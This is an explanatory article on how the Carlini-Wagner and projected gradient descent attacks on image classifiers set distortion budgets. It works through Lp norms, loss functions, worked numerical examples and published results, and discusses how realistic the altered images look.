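# Distortion budgets in the Carlini-Wagner and PGD attacks and the realism of the images they produce

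## Adversarial images, distances between images and what a distortion budget is

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered to make a classifier give it the wrong class. The alteration is usually slight, and often a person would not notice it. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an alteration. Any attack needs a distortion budget, which is a rule about how far it may change the picture, because without one it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

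Two well-known attacks use different kinds of distortion budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), penalizes the size of the change and looks for the smallest one that fools the classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues championed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), fixes a limit in advance and looks within it for the change that most increases the classifier's loss. This difference affects how the images look and makes images from the two attacks hard to compare.

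### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has hw brightness values, and a colour image has 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Most image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. One step, or grey level, is then 1/255, about 0.004. An attack adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ (delta), to the image x. Every value of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1 for the result to be a valid image.

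The classifiers are neural networks, which compute one raw score per class, called a logit, from the input x. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives probabilities that sum to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A loss function measures how bad this output is, given the true class. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. In this example, it is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is.

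Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the image. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass through the network and requires knowing the weights, which researchers call white-box access. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the network's answers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends the assumption of white-box access on the ground that a classifier that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, while the reverse does not hold.

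A targeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds only if the classifier outputs a particular wrong class, such as dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner point out that one can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted one against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. Untargeted attacks should therefore need smaller changes, so average distortions from the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable. The choice of class also matters enough among targeted attacks that Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for the easiest wrong class, the hardest and one picked at random.

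### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all of this work measures distortion with an Lp norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2, the Lp norm is ordinary Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels that changed.

Take an image of four grey pixels with values 51, 128, 128 and 230 out of 255. An attack raises the first by 6 grey levels and lowers the third by 8, so δ = (6, 0, −8, 0)/255. Two pixels changed, so the L0 norm is 2. The L2 norm is √(36 + 64)/255 = 10/255, or about 0.039. The L-infinity norm is 8/255, about 0.031. Other perturbations with exactly the same L2 norm can look quite different:

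| Change to the four pixels, in grey levels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, −8, 0 | 2 | 10/255 | 8/255 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4 | 10/255 | 5/255 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10/255 | 10/255 |

An L-infinity cap of 8/255 admits the first two and excludes the third. On a full-size picture, the choice of norm affects the pattern of the noise. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) say that L2 and L-infinity limits blur the whole image faintly, whereas a limit on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm) leaves a few strongly altered pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise.

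The size of the picture matters too, and here the three standard datasets differ enormously. MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey-scale, 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, which makes 3,072 values per picture. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in many sizes; the version common in this research has 1,000 classes, and researchers often resize the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. If every value in a picture moves by the same amount, the L2 norm is that amount times the square root of the number of values:

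| Dataset | L2 norm when every value moves 8 grey levels | Even change per value at an L2 norm of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 9.1 grey levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 4.6 grey levels |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | 12.2 | 0.66 grey levels |

An L2 norm of 1 can mean a change of nine grey levels on every pixel of a digit, or of less than one grey level on every value of a photograph. An L-infinity cap allows the same maximum change per value whatever the picture size. Some authors make L2 norms comparable across sizes by dividing them by the square root of the number of values, which gives a root-mean-square change per value.

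### The first search for a smallest change

For deep networks, the question of the smallest change goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). According to Biggio and Roli, the team set out to see what features networks had learned rather than to study security. They expected that the smallest change needed to turn one class into another would visibly alter the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

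Their problem, for an image x and a target class t, was:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where f gives the predicted class. The first condition is hard to work with, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another and leaves a gradient method nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

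The loss is now computed for the target class, so lowering it makes the network more likely to classify the picture as t, and c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If c is too high, the best solution leaves the picture almost unchanged and the attack fails, while if it is too low, the attack works but changes the picture more than necessary. The procedure solves the problem repeatedly for different values of c, using a general-purpose optimisation routine called L-BFGS, to look for the closest picture that still fools the network. A neural network's loss is not convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minima above the lowest point), so the procedure finds a change that works and is probably near the smallest, whereas with a convex loss it would find the true minimum.

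The team used this method to make AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average root-mean-square distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels. The distortions were larger on MNIST, where, across six simple classifiers, the average needed to reduce accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 grey levels. Size alone does not explain the effect, because when the team added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits became hardly readable but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

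### The fast gradient sign method

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the size of the change first. Their reasoning began with storage: an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier ought to ignore a perturbation in which no entry exceeds that precision. This suggests a cap on the L-infinity norm, which they wrote as epsilon (ε). The fast gradient sign method then takes a single step:

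δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

Here y is the true class, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. Suppose the gradient at the four pixels above is (0.9, −0.1, 0.02, −2.0) and ε is 8/255. The method moves the pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 grey levels. The third pixel moves as far as the fourth, even though it hardly affects the loss, because the L-infinity cap limits each pixel separately. If the loss were linear in the pixels, it would rise by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, here about 0.095, which is the largest increase possible under the cap.

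They used the same sum to explain why tiny changes work at all. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the method shifts the output by εmn. The cap ε stays fixed even when n grows into the thousands, so many negligible changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the output.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A stronger network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. For an ImageNet photograph, a cap of one grey level was enough to change the classification by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues give that cap as 0.007, about twice 1/255, because the network's inputs were on a different numerical scale, so epsilons from different papers can't always be compared directly. The method also has a targeted version, which subtracts the gradient of the loss for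 the target class. Both versions are designed for speed, and Carlini and Wagner warn against treating their perturbations as minimal. PGD uses more computation on the same capped problem, taking many smaller steps.

### Two questions for an attacker

An attacker can ask "how small a change is enough?" or "how much harm fits under this cap?" For an untargeted attack the two problems are:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

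maximise loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

in both cases with x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ. An attack on the first problem is a minimum-distortion attack, and an attack on the second is a fixed-budget attack. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a large benchmark of attacks, derive both from a single problem with two competing aims, a small perturbation and a confident misclassification. More of one generally costs some of the other.

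Suppose the smallest change that fools a network on some photograph has an L-infinity norm of 2/255. An ideal minimum-distortion attack stops there, where the network barely misclassifies the picture. A fixed-budget attack with a cap of 8/255 will normally use the remaining room to push the loss higher, so its picture contains more noise. If a second photograph needs a change of 11/255, the minimum-distortion attack returns a picture altered by that amount and counts it as a success, while the fixed-budget attack fails. The usual summary figures reflect this difference. Carlini and colleagues list two common definitions of robustness, which are measured in different units: the average worst-case loss within a given budget, and the average (or median) smallest distance to a misclassified picture.

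Researchers disagree about which question is better. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that the smallest changes are fine for studying how sensitive a network is, but that a real attacker who can alter the input up to some limit will choose the change that produces the most confident error. Earlier work in their own tradition supports this. Research on evading spam filters dates from 2004, and in 2013 Biggio's group was already running capped, gradient-based attacks on digit classifiers. The argument assumes that the attacker has no preference among pictures under the cap, which may not be true of an attacker who has to worry about somebody looking at the picture.

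### Three senses of realism

The norms stand in for human judgments of how similar two images look. Carlini and colleagues state the usual assumption that a small enough change does not change an image's true class, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity. "Looks realistic" can mean several things. An adversarial image has fidelity if a person comparing it with the original sees no difference. It has naturalness if a person who sees it alone takes it for an unaltered picture. It has label preservation if people still see the original class in it. Fidelity is the most demanding of these. If the original is an ordinary photograph and nobody can tell the two apart side by side, the altered picture also looks natural and keeps its class.

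This division roughly follows *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which classifies attackers by the constraints their inputs must meet. One of its examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through, so they accept cropping or footage filmed from a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. The pirate has to preserve the content, but the picture need not closely match the original. The MNIST digits at ε = 0.25 are similar. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people read them without difficulty, but a shift of about 64 grey levels is obvious in a nearly black-and-white picture.

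An altered picture can also look natural when it is far from the original. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing attacks with human viewers, discusses attacks that recolour parts of a photograph. A wall looks plausible in many colours, so a recoloured wall may not arouse suspicion even if the picture's L2 and L-infinity distances from the original are huge. *SCOOTER* therefore sets two conditions for such images. Human annotators must give the altered picture the same label as the original, and their ratings of how modified it looks must, on average, stay within a set tolerance of their ratings for real pictures.

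A perturbation with a small norm can still change an image's correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. In an ImageNet photograph, they replace a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 norm of 19, which on a 224 by 224 picture equals a change of about 12 grey levels to every value. Random noise of the same norm leaves the bird recognisable. These perturbations reverse the usual attack by changing what people see while keeping the classifier's answer the same, but they fit within the same budgets. On MNIST, perturbations made by hand within an L-infinity cap of 0.4 led people to change their label for 88% of the digits. One published defence was mathematically proven to keep its classifier's answer unchanged under any perturbation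 within that cap for 87% of test digits.

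## The Carlini-Wagner attack: searching for the smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another network of the same design. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled both distilled and ordinary networks on every picture they tried. They started from Szegedy and colleagues' problem of finding the smallest change δ that moves an image x into a chosen target class t. The attack comes in three versions, for the L2, L0 and L-infinity norms. The L2 version is the simplest, and the L0 version runs it as a subroutine.

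### From a condition to a penalty

The first step is to replace the condition on the predicted class with a function g that is zero or less exactly when the network puts the picture in class t. Carlini and Wagner tried seven such functions and settled on the gap between logits:

g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

where x′ = x + δ and Zᵢ is the logit for class i. Suppose the target is "dog" and the logits are 9 for cat, 4 for truck and 2 for dog. The gap is 7. It shrinks as dog's logit rises or cat's falls, and it reaches zero when dog draws level with its strongest rival. After that g stays at zero, so extra confidence in "dog" earns nothing.

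The second step adds g to the distance as a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalizes failing to fool the network. (Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distortion by c instead, so a high c has the opposite effect in their version.) Suppose one perturbation has a squared length of 0.1 and leaves a gap of 3, while another has a squared length of 0.4 and closes the gap. At c = 0.05 their totals are 0.25 and 0.4, so the first has the lower total even though the network still classifies that image correctly. At c = 1 the totals are 3.1 and 0.4, so the perturbation that fools the network has the lower total.

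For a suitable c, the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one. Carlini and Wagner found it best to use the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. When they ran the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100, it rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger distortions, because a high c makes gradient descent move quickly towards an image that fools the network and do little to keep the distance small. The smallest successful c gave a distortion within 5% of the best from any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

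The attack finds this value by a modified binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In the test of loss functions, the search took 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps for one picture and one target class. Each step used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each variable. Most of the steps were probably unnecessary, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

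### Why the logit gap beat cross-entropy

Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner compared their seven candidates on 1,000 random MNIST cases. Three of them are enough to show the pattern. The figures are mean L2 distortions, with success rates in brackets:

| Loss | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
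| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |

The attack always succeeded with cross-entropy, but the perturbations were 25% to 29% longer than with the logit gap. The probability gap had the lowest mean on the hardest classes, 2.93, but that mean covers only the 18% of cases where the attack succeeded, which were presumably the easy ones. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, which is hard to reconcile with a table in which three others often failed.

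Their explanation is based on how the scores change between the original picture and the adversarial one. The target's logit rises in a nearly straight line along that path, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start. If there are two classes and the target starts 10 logits behind, closing the gap from 10 to 9 raises the target's probability by only 0.00008, whereas closing it from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.23. A loss built on probabilities therefore needs a very large c before the attack changes the picture at all, and the same c then outweighs the distance term once the curve steepens. For one of these losses, the average c was a million. The logit gap falls by 1 in both steps, so a loss built on logits can use a single c for the whole path.

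Carlini and Wagner say that a similar argument applies to cross-entropy, but it seems to fit less well there, because taking the logarithm of the probability undoes most of the flattening. In the same example, cross-entropy falls by 1.0 at the start and by 0.62 at the end. This may be why cross-entropy never failed outright. Its drawback is that it never reaches zero, so it still rewards extra confidence after the network has changed its answer.

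The attack also succeeds against distillation because it uses logits. Distillation made the logits much larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482 on a distilled network, compared with 5.8 on an ordinary one. Softmax turned these large logits into probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the gradient to zero. Several earlier attacks relied on that gradient, so they failed even though adversarial images existed. The logit gap bypasses softmax, so its gradient isn't rounded to zero.

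### Keeping the pixels valid

Every value of x + δ must also lie between 0 and 1. The simplest method is to clip the picture back into that range after each step. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but it involves no epsilon and is not the PGD attack. They point out that the clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. A second method clips the picture only when computing the loss. A pixel can then drift far outside the range, where its gradient is zero and nothing brings it back.

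They chose a third method, a change of variables. Instead of searching over δ, the attack searches over a new variable w, with one entry per pixel value:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, whatever the value of w. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10. Raising w to 2 gives 0.98, and raising it further brings the pixel ever closer to 1 without passing it. The L2 attack then becomes a problem with no side conditions:

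minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · g(½(tanh(w) + 1))

The substitution is convenient, but it isn't the reason the distortions are small. With the logit gap and random targets, the mean distortion was 3.47 with the substitution, 3.41 with simple clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, so the attack can also start from several random points near the original picture. Carlini and Wagner draw these points from a ball whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial image found so far.

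### Kappa and the decision boundary

The final version of the loss has one more parameter, kappa (κ), which sets the margin by which the network must misclassify the picture:

g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, the setting that Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, the loss term reaches zero as soon as the target class's score matches the highest other score. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that the distance term then pulls the picture back towards the original until the target's score falls behind again, so the picture oscillates around the margin. The attack keeps the least distorted of the successful pictures it passes through, which the network only just gets wrong. It fails if there were none.

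A higher κ requires the target's logit to exceed every other by a wider margin. At κ = 20, the margin must be 20, which makes the target about 485 million times as probable as its nearest rival. This greater confidence requires more distortion. If the target's logit starts 10 below the highest and the gap closes at a steady rate as the perturbation grows, raising κ from 0 to 10 doubles the perturbation's length. Carlini and Wagner raised κ to make images that also fool other networks. Because logits have no common scale, the same κ can be much harder to reach on one network than on another. A margin of 20 is far harder to reach on the ordinary network above than on the distilled network.

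### What limits the perturbation

The objective does not cap δ. The only hard limit is the valid pixel range, which would allow an L2 norm of up to 55 on a CIFAR-10 image. Carlini and Wagner counted every image that reached the target class as a success, "no matter how much change was required". A success rate of 100% therefore means only that the search always found an image that reached the target class, and the network's robustness has to be judged from the distortions.

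The size of the distortion depends on the picture, the target class and the network. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distortion was 0.17 for the easiest wrong class and 0.51 for the hardest. Distillation made the attack somewhat harder, raising the mean for random targets from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images, has a much larger effect. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, attacked a very small MNIST network before and after such training. On the same 35 cases, the mean L-infinity distortion of the Carlini-Wagner images rose from 0.042 to 0.18, or from about 11 grey levels to 46. The same attack with the same settings can therefore produce images that look very different because one network is harder to fool than another.

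### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. After each run, it multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of g at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed to fooling the network. It then freezes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. This continues until the L2 attack fails with the remaining pixels. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change would be simpler, but it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

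The L-infinity norm raises a different problem. Only the largest change counts, so the gradient of the norm acts on one pixel value at a time. If two values have changed by nearly the same amount, descent reduces one while the other grows, and then the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold tau (τ):

minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

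Tau starts at 1, which permits any change. If all the changes in a round end up below tau, the attack multiplies tau by 0.9 and runs again from the solution it just found. Otherwise it stops. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial images, describes tau as a limit on the perturbation that falls with each iteration. Tau drops below 8/255, a common cap for PGD, after 33 reductions. The L-infinity version thus resembles a fixed-budget attack rerun under a tighter and tighter cap, except that the final cap depends on the image.

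### The results of 2017

Carlini and Wagner presented the attack at a security conference in 2017. They tested it on 1,000 pictures from each of three datasets. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were small, and the second was only 80% accurate at a time when the best networks reached 95%. For ImageNet they used Inception v3, a large network that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The L2 attack succeeded every time, with these mean distortions:

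| Dataset | Easiest wrong class | Random wrong class | Hardest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner label the first column "untargeted" and the last "least likely". They approximated both by sampling 100 of the 1,000 classes. The MNIST means are much lower than those in the test of loss functions, so figures from the two tables should not be mixed.

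For random targets, the root-mean-square change per value was about 16 grey levels on MNIST, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on ImageNet. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet it was less than a fifth of a grey level, so small that rounding the picture to whole grey levels can undo the attack unless the attacker allows for it. Carlini and Wagner allowed for rounding and reported success rates for the rounded pictures.

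The best earlier L2 attack was DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary between classes. Its mean distortion was 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, compared with 0.17 and 0.32 for the new attack. In the L0 norm, the new attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST for random targets, compared with 45 for the best earlier result.

The L-infinity results were closer. With random targets on CIFAR-10, the new attack had a mean distortion of 0.013, against 0.014 for an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. For the easiest wrong class the older method did better, with 0.0078 against 0.0092, although Carlini and Wagner write in their introduction that the new attacks gave less distortion in every case. They also write that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one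 grey level. This cannot have been typical, since the mean for random targets was 0.006, or about 1.5 grey levels.

Carlini and Wagner printed grids in which they turned one digit of each class into every other class. Almost all the L2 images looked the same as the originals to them, but turning a 7 into a 6 left a visible change. The same pair was the worst case for the L-infinity attack, which also made a few other noticeable changes. The L0 attack generally left noticeable marks on the digits, as one might expect, because the L0 norm does not measure how much each pixel changes. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 grids, Carlini and Wagner could not tell any L2 or L-infinity image from its original. These are their impressions of one picture per class, so they are weak evidence about what other viewers would notice.

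Carlini and Wagner also ran the attack on an all-black image. An earlier L0 attack had produced recognisable target digits for 0, 2, 3 and 5, but with the new attack no digit was recognisable under any of the three norms. An attack that gets closer to the smallest possible change apparently makes the image look less like the target class.

### How close the attack comes to the true minimum

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the distortion an attack achieves is only an upper bound on the smallest that would work, since a better search might find a smaller one. A lower bound, below which no perturbation can succeed, requires a proof about the network.

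For a tiny network, one can compute the minimum itself. Carlini and colleagues trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and applied Reluplex, a program that proves whether any adversarial image exists within a given distance. By repeating the query at different distances, they closed in on the minimum to within 0.001. They tried ten digits with nine target classes each, and compared the results with those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table shows the cases in which Reluplex finished:

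| Network and norm | Cases finished | Carlini-Wagner mean | True minimum, mean | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In many cases the attack did much worse than its average, and the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the minimum was 21% to 47% smaller. Gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum. A small initial step towards the true solution corrected this, but random steps did not help much. The experiment did not cover the L2 norm, where the attack is strongest, and nobody could run it on a network of practical size.

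On larger networks, researchers can only compare attacks with one another, and the Carlini-Wagner attack no longer leads these comparisons. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann et al., 2018) introduced an attack called DDN that reached comparable L2 distortions in as few as 100 steps.

A year later, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, found cases where the Carlini-Wagner attack made a network look far more robust than it was. They tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L2 caps each, and measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attack may change them by up to the cap. Robust accuracy averaged 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 35.6% under their own attack, FAB. In the worst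 case, it was 65 percentage points higher under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under the best attack.

The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues scores attacks from 0 to 100, where 100 means matching the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each picture. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the best Carlini-Wagner implementation scored 96.0 in the L2 norm, and the best attack overall scored 98.9. The difference was larger on some defended networks, such as one with a certified defence, where the scores were 60.3 and 88.7. On an adversarially trained network, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 95.2 in one software library and 44.8 in another.

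These scores are somewhat unfair to the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the benchmark allowed only 2,000 passes through the network, while most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of c. The L-infinity version did worse and ranked among the five weakest attacks for that norm on CIFAR-10. One library's L-infinity version fooled an adversarially trained network on every picture and still scored 0.6.

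DDN ranked first for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in that benchmark. FMN, introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021), was also in the top five on both datasets, and it works in all the common norms. In July 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) assembled seven minimum-distortion attacks for testing defences, and the Carlini-Wagner attack was no longer among them. Its L2 combination uses ALMA, PDGD and a new minimum-distortion version of a PGD-type attack. DDN was in the pool, but the selection procedure, which favours attacks that add something to those already chosen, left it out.

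## Projected gradient descent: doing the most harm under a fixed cap

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to break a defence. Mądry and colleagues wanted to build one, and their attack follows from the way they defined success. They first fix a set S of perturbations that an attacker may use. A good network is then one whose loss stays low even when the attacker picks the worst perturbation in S for every picture. With θ for the network's weights, the problem is:

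minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ ∈ S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Statisticians have studied min-max problems of this kind since Abraham Wald's work around 1940. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training.

The set S is the distortion budget. Mądry and colleagues mostly used the L-infinity ball, in which each pixel value may change by up to ε in either direction.

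If the inner maximum is low enough, no perturbation in S can fool the network, even one from an attack that nobody has invented yet. This made the formulation appealing, since many earlier defences addressed only particular attacks. But the guarantee covers only perturbations in S, and it depends on finding the true maximum. A network's loss has many local maxima, and PGD finds only one at a time, which may not be the highest. The robust accuracy it measures is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

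### The algorithm

PGD needs a cap ε, a step size α and a number of steps. For an L-infinity cap it works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation in S, usually by drawing each entry uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture at x + δ.
3. Add α to every entry of δ where the gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Project δ back onto the ball, which means replacing it with the nearest perturbation that respects the cap.
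5. Clip the values of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. If the budget allows restarts, run the whole procedure again from other random perturbations and keep the most harmful result.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to one update:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x + δ, y)) )

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping together. With a single step of size ε from the unaltered picture, this is the fast gradient sign method. The advantage of several smaller steps is that PGD recomputes the gradient along the way, so it can follow a loss that curves.

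Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient because it makes the step size easier to choose. Each pixel value moves by exactly α, however steep or flat the loss is. On CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8 grey levels and α to 2, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. Seven steps can move a value 14 grey levels, almost the full 16-level width of its allowed range. On MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they took 40 steps of 0.01 under a cap of 0.3. The method has changed little since. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, train CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of 2 grey levels under a cap of 8.

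### Projection under the two norms

In an example with four grey pixels of values 128, 5, 90 and 200, PGD has so far reached δ = (7, −4, 0, 2) in grey levels. If the signs of the gradient are plus, minus, plus and minus, and α is 2, the next step gives (9, −6, 2, 0).

Under an L-infinity cap of 8, projection clips each entry separately to the range from −8 to 8. Only the first entry is outside that range, so δ becomes (8, −6, 2, 0). The picture would then have the values 136, −1, 92 and 200. The second value is not a valid brightness, so the final clipping raises it to 0, which leaves δ = (8, −5, 2, 0).

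An L2 cap limits the length of the whole perturbation. The length of (9, −6, 2, 0) is √(81 + 36 + 4) = 11. If the cap is 5.5, projection multiplies every entry by 5.5/11:

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖₂)

The projection halves every change, giving (4.5, −3, 1, 0), whereas the L-infinity projection altered only the entry that broke the limit. An L2 attack also usually steps along the gradient, rescaled to length α, rather than along its sign, so values that affect the loss more move further.

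Clipping to valid pixel values cannot break either cap. The original image is valid, so clipping never moves a pixel farther from its original value.

### Restarts and the local maxima

To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, and the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points in the ball. One photograph can therefore have many noise patterns that do nearly equal harm, and the random start largely determines which of them a viewer sees.

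The team took the clustering as evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist the others too. They offered this as a conjecture and acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

Restarts made some difference on MNIST. The adversarially trained network classified 93.2% of digits correctly under a single 40-step run. Twenty restarts reduced this to 90.4%, and twenty restarts of 100 steps each reduced it to 89.3%. Presumably some digits lay so close to the decision boundary that a slightly higher loss changed the network's answer.

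### The results of 2017

On CIFAR-10 the team trained the same large network in three ways and attacked each version with a cap of 8 grey levels. The table gives the share of the 10,000 test pictures that each network classified correctly:

| Training | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign pictures | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
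| PGD pictures | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The second network did better on pictures altered by the fast gradient sign method than on unaltered ones, but got every PGD picture wrong. It had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces. The third network's accuracy of 45.8% was a record for a test of this kind, although the team called it "still far from satisfactory". PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight percentage points.

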